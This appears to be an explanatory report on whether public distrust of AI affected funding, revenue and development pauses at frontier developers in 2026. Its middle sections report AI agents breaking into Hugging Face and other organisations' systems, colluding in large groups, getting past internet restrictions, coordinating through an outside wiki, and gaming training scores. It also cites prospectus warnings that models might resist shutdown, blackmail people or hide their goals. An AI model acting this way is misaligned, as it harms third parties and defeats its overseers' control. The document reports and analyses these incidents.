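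Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but their enormous advertising businesses can absorb the cost of a chatbot's mistakes. A modest fall in their share prices would also have little effect on their funding. After an abnormal fall of 2.5%, a company that wanted to raise $10 billion by selling shares would have to issue about 2.6% more of them. A company that pays for its data centers from revenue or bonds might not need to sell any shares. A lasting risk premium of several percentage points would be far more expensive, because it would apply to all the new capital the company raises from shareholders.

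News from a private developer can also affect other companies' share prices. In early February 2026, Anthropic released a tool that let Claude review legal documents and track compliance. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell information and software to lawyers, then fell. Investors seem to have been reacting to how useful the product might be rather than to any harm it had done, so these falls are not good evidence that markets punish AI risk.

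Such spillovers also distort event studies, because the industry index is supposed to show what would have happened without the news. In the medical chatbot example, suppose the index fell only because the story made investors worry about every company with a similar product. The news then caused the whole 4% fall, but the event study attributes only 2.5% to it. If investors had instead expected customers to switch to rivals, the story might have pushed the index up by 1%. The expected return would then be +1.5% and the abnormal return −5.5%, which overstates the damage. Something like this happened in July 2020, when Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips and shares in its competitor AMD rose sharply.

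Johannesson and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that provides expert evidence in such lawsuits, suggest leaving the affected rivals out of the index, comparing the share with the whole market, or examining price movements within the day. These corrections work best when the news affects only a few companies. They may fail if a serious accident makes investors fear AI in general, because AI companies now make up so much of the market that the whole index would fall with them. Anthropic's planned listing would give researchers a frontier developer's share price to study, but the incidents that most frighten the public about AI could still be the ones whose effect on share prices is hardest to measure.

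## Have distrust and warnings of catastrophe made money harder to raise?

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first company built mainly around frontier AI models to list its shares. It had warned investors that its technology might threaten human survival, yet it raised more in its stock market debut than any company before it. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company's systems in July, struggled that autumn to raise about a fifth as much. As far as outsiders can tell, the difference was due more to the two companies' finances than to fear of AI.

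### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus that describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, and 93 of its 335 pages covered risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 pages to risks in its prospectus before listing in June.

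Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with little supervision. Models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a warning that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives.

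Anthropic also told investors that public distrust could cost them money. It wrote that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business even if its own models were not at fault. It listed community opposition to data centers as another risk because regulators might respond with new requirements or charges.

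Many of the 93 pages deal with ordinary problems such as keeping staff and depending on a few large customers, so the document is less alarming than its page count suggests. The blogger thezvi read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger because it wants to sound like a normal company.

### What investors paid

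Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The banks managing the sale then bought more shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*). Nvidia, Google and other business partners invested a further $26 billion privately. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered, and around half of the institutions that applied received none (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026).

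The share price then swung widely:

| Date in 2026 | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 | Anthropic sets the offer price |
| November 19 | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading, after opening at $111.50 |
| November 24 | $81.91 at the close | First close below the offer price |
| November 25 | $73.85 at the day's lowest | Lowest price to date |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close | Anthropic postpones training its next model |
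| December 3 | $121.04, last reported price | Record high of $123.20 earlier in the day |

The low comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the December prices come from finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie im Höhenflug* (2026).

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell before the sale, but they fell after financial news, and reports of existential risk had no visible effect. On September 28, Reuters described the warnings in a draft of the prospectus. In early October, prospective buyers still thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on November 5. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5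 trillion, including employees' stock options.

Public distrust may have contributed to the later fall in Anthropic's share price. *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, attributes the slump to doubts about the returns on AI spending, the large number of new shares, higher interest rates and cheaper competitors. It also mentions the data-center skeptics who had just won state and federal office. A market analyst told The Straits Times that slower construction of data centers could slow Anthropic's development and reduce its revenue. If other investors reasoned the same way, local opposition had begun to affect the price of a frontier developer's shares. But commentators can rarely test their explanations of past price moves, and the share price more than recovered within ten days even though the newly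 elected skeptics remained.

### Why the sale does not prove that warnings are free

A record share sale, like record capital spending, doesn't rule out a loss from the warnings, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. If the warnings lowered the price by 5%, Anthropic could have charged about $87.40 a share without them and raised roughly $4.3 billion more from the 980 million shares.

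The warnings also contained little that was new to investors. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Investors who took such statements seriously had weeks or years to adjust what they would pay, so any effect on the price would have come before the prospectus.

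The threat of shareholder lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. But candor also carries legal risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

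The risk of human extinction may not affect an AI company's share price. thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Suppose an investor expects $100 of Anthropic shares to be worth $120 in a year, and $100 of government bonds to be worth $104. A 10% chance of extinction cuts those expected values to $108 and $93.60. The shares are still worth about 15% more than the bonds, so the investor has no financial reason to switch. Avoiding Anthropic would help only if it made extinction less likely, and one investor's decision barely changes that risk.

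If people survive a disaster, the law limits what shareholders can lose. A 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage amounts to an average of $100 billion of harm. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so if Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, their average loss is at most $15 billion, or 1% of the share price. Other people bear the rest, at least $85 billion. An investor who also owns shares in many other companies might bear some of that damage through them, but selling Anthropic shares would not prevent it.

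Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, therefore wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to people other than shareholders. He says the prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of professional skills. His proposal resembles the double materiality that Allmendinger and colleagues favor, but he adds that harm to others may eventually cost shareholders money too. A successful share sale shows only that investors accepted the risk to themselves.

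### Does talk of danger attract investors?

Some observers think that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies raise money. Some argue that a technology that could destroy humanity must be extremely powerful, which makes investors want to own it. Others argue that warnings make a developer look more responsible than its competitors, which appeals to business customers who fear an embarrassing failure.

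An Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News calls AI's enormous risk and potential, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point", and says the company courts businesses by emphasizing safety. The State of AI, a little-known commentary site, argues that for years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little harm to itself because the subject set the company apart. Neither offers evidence that an investor paid more because of a warning.

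Other commentators expect warnings to put investors off. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models could limit AI companies' growth, and that retail investors "have every reason to question that path". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might therefore pay less.

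thezvi's reading of the prospectus is a problem for the advertising theory. If Anthropic believed that talk of extinction sold shares, it should have emphasized the subject in the document that sold them. Lawyers shape such documents, though, and may have removed the dramatic language for their own reasons. The founders' letter in the same filing still says that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

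Investors' reaction on November 30 fits the theory that they value caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day after it announced that it would postpone the main training of its next model from November to January to meet its safety goals. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, according to the Korean report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), which attributes part of Anthropic's gain to greater confidence in the company. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with the index, the abnormal return was about 14.4%.

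But three other things may have raised the price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investors' article, lists rumors of strong November revenue, reports that Anthropic was about to announce a discovery about encryption, and the company's entry into the global MSCI stock indexes. Funds that copy an index must buy the shares of any company that joins it, regardless of its safety policy. The shares had also traded for only six days before the announcement, too short a time to establish how they normally move.

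Investors also had some warning of the delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in the safety of new systems. The rise therefore cannot show that investors reward caution, but it suggests that a developer can announce a delay of at least six weeks without losing their support.

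### OpenAI's harder autumn

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI was in early talks that could value it at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. The higher valuation under discussion suggests that the break-in did not badly frighten investors.

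Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, found less demand than it expected, and lowered its goal to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) described a first installment in early November, but OpenAI had still not completed the round on December 1. Stephan's *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* (2026) reports that an adviser to wealthy individuals said none of his clients wanted to take part, which had never happened before with an AI lab's round.

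Investors' reported complaints were about the returns on AI spending in general and OpenAI's losses in particular. In its most recent quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other. A general fear of AI disasters would also have given investors reason to avoid Anthropic, but many wanted more of its shares than they could get.

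OpenAI's own safety concerns may have delayed its fundraising. The company filed for a stock market listing in June, hoping to complete it in 2026, but later postponed it to the first half of 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signaled that the company would not go ahead with a listing amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company with large losses also has a financial reason to wait for a better market, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered. Even the reduced valuation OpenAI was seeking was almost 50% higher than its valuation in March.

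### Customers and revenue

AI companies get money from customers as well as investors, and customers have been buying more. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. In a year, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 annually rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). OpenAI told the Financial Times that 1.2 billion people used its products every week and that nearly 100 million paid. The polls described earlier became more negative over the same period.

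Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when leading labs disclosed a series of incidents, but thezvi attributes the slowdown to models that compared poorly with those of competitors, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, and seasonal habits. The incidents are also an unlikely explanation because OpenAI's annualized revenue (a short period's sales projected over a full year) grew by more than 70% in the quarter of the Hugging Face break-in.

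People may pay for systems they distrust partly because they can check the results. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and a programmer can run the code Claude writes to see whether it works. A company needs much more trust in an AI agent to let it pay invoices unsupervised. If this explanation is right, distrust will reduce revenue mainly when developers try to sell systems that work with less supervision, and the figures for 2026 provide little evidence about that.

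The totals also leave out people who stayed away. OpenAI could have 1.2 billion weekly users and still have lost 100 million others to distrust. A good test would be for researchers to tell some randomly chosen customers about an incident, then compare their purchases with those of customers who had not heard about it.

The opinions of a few corporate managers may affect an AI company's revenue more than the worries of millions of citizens. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract. Most of the company's revenue also depends on how much customers use its models, so it could fall within weeks if one of the largest customers lost confidence.

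On the day of Anthropic's listing, opponents protested outside its headquarters and near the Nasdaq exchange in New York, and an open letter that week urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A boycott of the shares had little chance of stopping the sale. Even if a third of the orders had disappeared, investors would still have ordered four times as many shares as Anthropic offered. Orders exaggerate demand, though, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order often ask for more than they want.

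A customer boycott could do more damage, since a developer may not have other customers waiting to replace those who leave. But Anthropic's prospectus describes computing power as scarce and in high demand. While that lasts, a developer may be able to use the capacity one customer gives up to serve another.

### When the government is the unhappy customer

The United States government is the clearest case of a customer leaving over trust. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department also designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which marks it as a danger to national security.

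Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Other customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

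Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban, so losing the government as a customer did not stop its growth. The ban may still have reduced its revenue, because federal agencies and their contractors might otherwise have spent a great deal on Claude in 2026.

Many Americans worry that AI companies have too few limits, whereas the administration objected to a limit that Anthropic had set. Anthropic's refusal could therefore raise the public's trust in the company while lowering the government's. A developer that tries to win customers by being cautious may lose some of the largest ones.

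### Lenders and insurers

According to The Irish Times, Anthropic has indicated that it probably will not sell more shares for the foreseeable future, so its later funding depends more on lenders. Lenders should worry about disasters more than shareholders do because, unlike shareholders, they get back at most the loan and the interest even if the company becomes ten times as valuable.

Lenders have been warier than shareholders. Bond-fund managers expect the main rating agencies to rate Anthropic's debt just below investment grade, the minimum rating that many pension funds and insurers require, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Some of the riskier debt tied to Anthropic's financing has yielded more than 10%. But the managers' stated concern is the company's commitment to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on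 computing power and infrastructure.

A better rating would save Anthropic a modest amount on its existing $15 billion credit line. The interest rate is 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark if the company has an A rating and 1.25 points above it at the lowest investment grade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the difference would be $75 million a year. For larger sums, it has relied on the chipmaker Broadcom, which supported most of a $35 billion deal to buy chips that Anthropic rents. In October, Broadcom announced another deal worth $63 billion. Lenders who doubt Anthropic can rely on Broadcom's credit instead.

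Insurers receive a fixed premium and must pay when something goes wrong, so they have even more reason than lenders to focus on catastrophe. Anthropic says in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic may have to pay for such an incident itself, and victims may go uncompensated if the damage exceeds the company's assets.

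Investors knew about this gap when they bought the shares. The gap would constrain developers more if a law, a lender or a large customer required them to have insurance before training or selling a model. An insurer's refusal could then stop a project that investors were willing to fund.

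## Do developers slow down when their incidents become public?

Developers can also choose to stop a project without waiting for an insurer or a legislature. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in 2026, a year in which their AI agents entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Publicity can't have caused a pause that began before the incident became public, though managers may have stopped work because they expected a story to come out. Even a pause that followed bad publicity may have had another cause.

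### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies that paused. In 2026, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* on August 26 and *Path to Astra* on September 1. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on August 31 of that year. The table combines these accounts with news reports, including the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

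| Case | Developer knew | Developer acted | Public learned | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | Early signs in late May; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 19 | Break-in on July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Some training for two weeks; the largest planned run until August 28 |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems during tests | July | Day not given | July 30 | Outside cyber evaluations, resumed by August 31; higher-risk training for several weeks |
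| OpenAI finds that Astra may be capable of critical cyberattacks | August 7 | August 7 | August 7 | Parts of Astra's development and release, until about September |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems, May | Not stated | Not stated | September 18 | No pause reported |
| OpenAI's agents misuse a German wiki, June | Weeks before the public | Not stated | September | No separate pause reported |
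| OpenAI's agents exceed their instructions on federal websites, summer | Not stated | Not stated | September 25 | No separate pause reported |
| An OpenAI model reaches the internet during training | September 20 | September 20 for that run; by September 25 for others | September 25 | That run for good; other training of the most capable models until October 1 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorized behavior | By September 28 | By September 28 | September 28 | Public release; OpenAI was still holding the model back on November 18 |
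| Anthropic prepares its next model (no incident) | – | November | November 30 | Main training, from November until at least January |

### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI had evidence that its agents were misbehaving almost two months before the public did. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others when it should have been working alone, and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On July 5, the company opened a security investigation because agents had overloaded an internal service. Its leaders did not know about the messages. They repaired the service and restarted the cyber evaluations, which test how well models can attack computer systems. Within days, the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another safety group, later found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating and that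 700 of them joined the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as missed warnings. Private knowledge of them did not lead to a pause, partly because it never reached the people who could have ordered one. OpenAI's inaction in May therefore does not prove that its managers would have ignored the danger until outsiders found out.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 19, an internal alert led OpenAI to begin stopping its evaluations. Its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

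So OpenAI began to stop work two days before anyone could publicly blame it. Hugging Face's announcement may still have mattered, because it gave OpenAI's investigators something to compare with their own evidence. Once law enforcement had the case, OpenAI could hardly expect its role to stay secret.

The longer pauses are harder to attribute to publicity. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This kind of training has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also held back its largest planned run while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI described these measures on August 18, four weeks after admitting its role in the break-in.

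Other things had changed in those four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety framework then required it to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Members of Congress were calling for new controls, and Rep. Lieu's office was publicizing a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Forkast reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a July 28 podcast that the company might need to pace development.

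OpenAI told reporters that its measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules suggest that both the break-in and Astra's abilities influenced OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI required closer monitoring of training and testing for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and added a further requirement for Astra alone.

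None of this separates the effect of the break-in from the effect of the publicity about it. An attack on another company would have alarmed OpenAI's managers even if the public had never heard of it. Isolating the effect of publicity would require comparing this attack with a similar one that stayed secret, which outsiders could not study.

### Slowdowns nobody outside knew about

Anthropic slowed some of its work months before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun earning high scores in ways its developers did not want. In April it froze all changes to the tasks and scoring systems it uses for reinforcement learning. The freeze lasted about a month, and Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of these training environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work,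 and paused most new product features.

The public learned of the rollback and the freeze in August, so neither was a response to public anger about an incident. Anthropic described them when it had its own breaches to explain and had reason to appear careful. A month without changes to training tasks is a much smaller slowdown than a month without training. But Anthropic's account means a list of announced pauses misses some slowdowns, and other developers may have had similar ones they never mentioned.

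In July, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. Anthropic does not say which day the halt began. If it began before July 30, criticism of Anthropic's own breaches cannot have triggered it, although the company may already have expected that criticism.

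In either case, publicity about OpenAI came first. One developer's disclosure slowed some work at another because it revealed a danger the two might share, and this did not require public anger.

Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, but the public had no chance to judge whether that was long enough. Most of the training had resumed by the time the company announced the pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

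Two weeks after disclosing its breaches, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to slow down. Both companies had disclosed serious incidents and were preparing to list their shares, so publicity alone does not explain why they reached different conclusions about their largest projects. However, OpenAI's incident was much larger.

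### Did exposure cause OpenAI's September pause?

OpenAI's next pause looked like a reaction to exposure. On Friday, September 25, the company disclosed that agents searching federal websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI decided to halt training hours later, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

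OpenAI gives a different reason, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically, but staff had to stop it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

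The dates partly support this account. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That puts the start at September 20, five days before the public knew about either matter. But OpenAI describes the wider pause as a later decision, so the 11 days may include time when only one run had stopped. If OpenAI decided on the wider pause on September 25, that pause lasted six days, and the expected headlines could have influenced the decision.

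OpenAI's conditions for resuming also suggest that the training incident was the main cause of the pause. It wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap in its internet restrictions and to test the system further. During the pause, it blocked internet access from its training environment and had teams of agents try to escape, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI could have announced a pause for appearances without doing this work, though METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs it made after their separate review.

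The federal government, at least, was not forcing OpenAI to stop. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Incidents that led to no known pause

In response to an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed on September 18 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. KTVU's account mentions no pause, and the publicity is not known to have slowed any training.

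OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki in June to store information and coordinate with one another. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the company acknowledged this after researchers traced the activity. TechRadar accuses OpenAI of hiding the incident for weeks. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behavior during training and testing.

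Without a disclosure standard, the developer chooses when the public learns of an incident, so the order of events is weaker evidence of whether publicity slows development. A company can hold back an incident until it has a pause or a repair to announce at the same time. The pause then appears to come before the publicity, even if fear of publicity caused it.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for pressure from inside the company than for public pressure. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the model's release over safety concerns its researchers raised. The staff knew about the model's behavior before the public did and could object without waiting for a public incident. Two months of earlier incidents may have made managers more willing to listen, since another would have been embarrassing and possibly expensive.

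OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, still named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back. But OpenAI kept developing newer versions, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since followed.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more powerful models. Earlier versions committed it to pausing the training of a model, regardless of public scrutiny, if the model's capabilities outgrew Anthropic's ability to make it safe.

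Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Security Careers Help, which relays a TIME report. It also promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

The new rule itself takes competition into account. If Anthropic found a serious danger in a model while a rival was ahead, it would no longer have to pause, as the old policy required. A company in second place could argue that stopping would only leave the most powerful systems to less careful developers. But if every company reasons this way, only the leader ever has to stop, and it may not believe it is ahead.

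When Anthropic withdrew the promise, it offered more transparency, replacing part of a fixed rule with public scrutiny. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, partly to help the company's departments work toward them together. Outsiders can criticize Anthropic for missing a goal, but a missed goal does not automatically stop a training run.

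### Calls to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic itself distinguishes between a company that puts safety ahead of speed in its own work and an industry that agrees on rules so that nobody gains by hurrying. It wants a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to agree on such rules as soon as possible.

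The letter is weak evidence that staff forced a slowdown, because leaders also signed it and the signatories asked for coordination between companies. The letter may have helped employees object to particular projects, but the researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible effect.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman also called for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta had disclosed in August that Muse had hacked another company during a test.

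Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model in a second part, published on November 30. "This delay was not caused by any safety incidents," he wrote, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He still thought stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become. Such limits would not slow development until models approached them, so the two companies were asking for different things even though both spoke of restraint.

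Some critics suspect that Anthropic's caution is good for its business. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in April when the company withheld a model from the public. She argued that this served its "safety first" image and made its claims harder for independent experts to check. Another expert quoted with her found Anthropic's claims substantial.

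Calls for regulation can also be self-interested. A law that slowed everyone would help the leaders keep their lead, and large companies can more easily pay for audits than small ones. A delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself is harder to explain this way, because its rivals may keep working. But the delay may have cost Anthropic little, since it had just completed its record share sale and its shares rose on the news. Self-interest and sincere concern can lead to the same decision, so a six-week delay is not enough evidence to tell which mattered more.

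Competition still limited how much Anthropic would slow down. In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though he recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to investors' demand for fast releases and the fear of falling behind.

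### How much time the pauses cost

Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If a pause had stopped all progress at the developer, it would have cost roughly the following:

| Pause | Length | Loss if all progress had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | 2 weeks | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | At most 39 days | 1.6 points |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | At most 11 days | 0.5 points |
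| Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks | 1.7 points |

The 39 days began on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, and ended on August 28, when it restarted the run. The two summer pauses overlapped, so OpenAI lost at most 50 days, or about two points on the index, which is still too few to detect reliably.

The true loss was probably smaller, since both companies continued other research. Amodei says smaller projects will make up for some of Anthropic's delay, but by no means all of it. If OpenAI progressed at half its usual speed for the full 50 days, it lost about one point. Half speed is an assumption, because the companies have not published enough about their training to measure the actual slowdown.

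New safety requirements could slow development more than the pauses, because they continue after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If the supply of computing is fixed, that leaves about five-sixths as much for the original work, which is like losing two months of computing a year. The pauses account for at most 50 days. However, OpenAI can buy more computing, and the monitoring does not apply to everything it does.

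Anthropic's 14-day wait should have a much smaller effect. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 10% faster than the previous one. During the wait, they still have the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed, or about 1.3 days of work. With a 90-day wait, they would lose about eight days. These losses would be larger if each new model sped up research by much more than 10%.

Developers postponed most of the work they stopped and lost the rest. OpenAI abandoned the model that reached the internet on September 20 and quarantined the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The computing used for those models is lost, although the engineers keep what they learned. OpenAI's largest run resumed after its delay, and Anthropic plans to start its postponed training in January if it is satisfied with its progress on safety.

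Developers may recover some of the lost time, since repairing faulty training tasks makes them less likely to have to discard days of training later, as Anthropic did in February. But moving people to safety work can slow progress for longer than a pause does. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and other safety work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. When it reassigned staff in April, each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer.

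## Did public distrust slow or defund earlier technologies?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and resume training. In several older industries, people outside the companies decided when work would stop and resume, and enough years have passed to see how those decisions affected the technology.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others, including nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can restrain even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms. Because the project collects only cases where resistance succeeded, it can't show how often resistance works.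 The six cases below aren't a random sample either, so they are more useful for showing how distrust took effect than how often it did.

| Technology | What people feared | What they could see | Their lever | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Accidents and radiation | Plants, public hearings, the 1979 accident | Licensing hearings and courts | Reviews took two to three times as long; orders for reactors ended |
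| Genetically modified (GM) crops, EU | Harm to health and nature | Field trials | Government approvals | Field trials fell by about 80% |
| American supersonic airliner | Sonic booms, noise, cost | Test flights over a city | Federal funding | Congress ended the program in 1971 |
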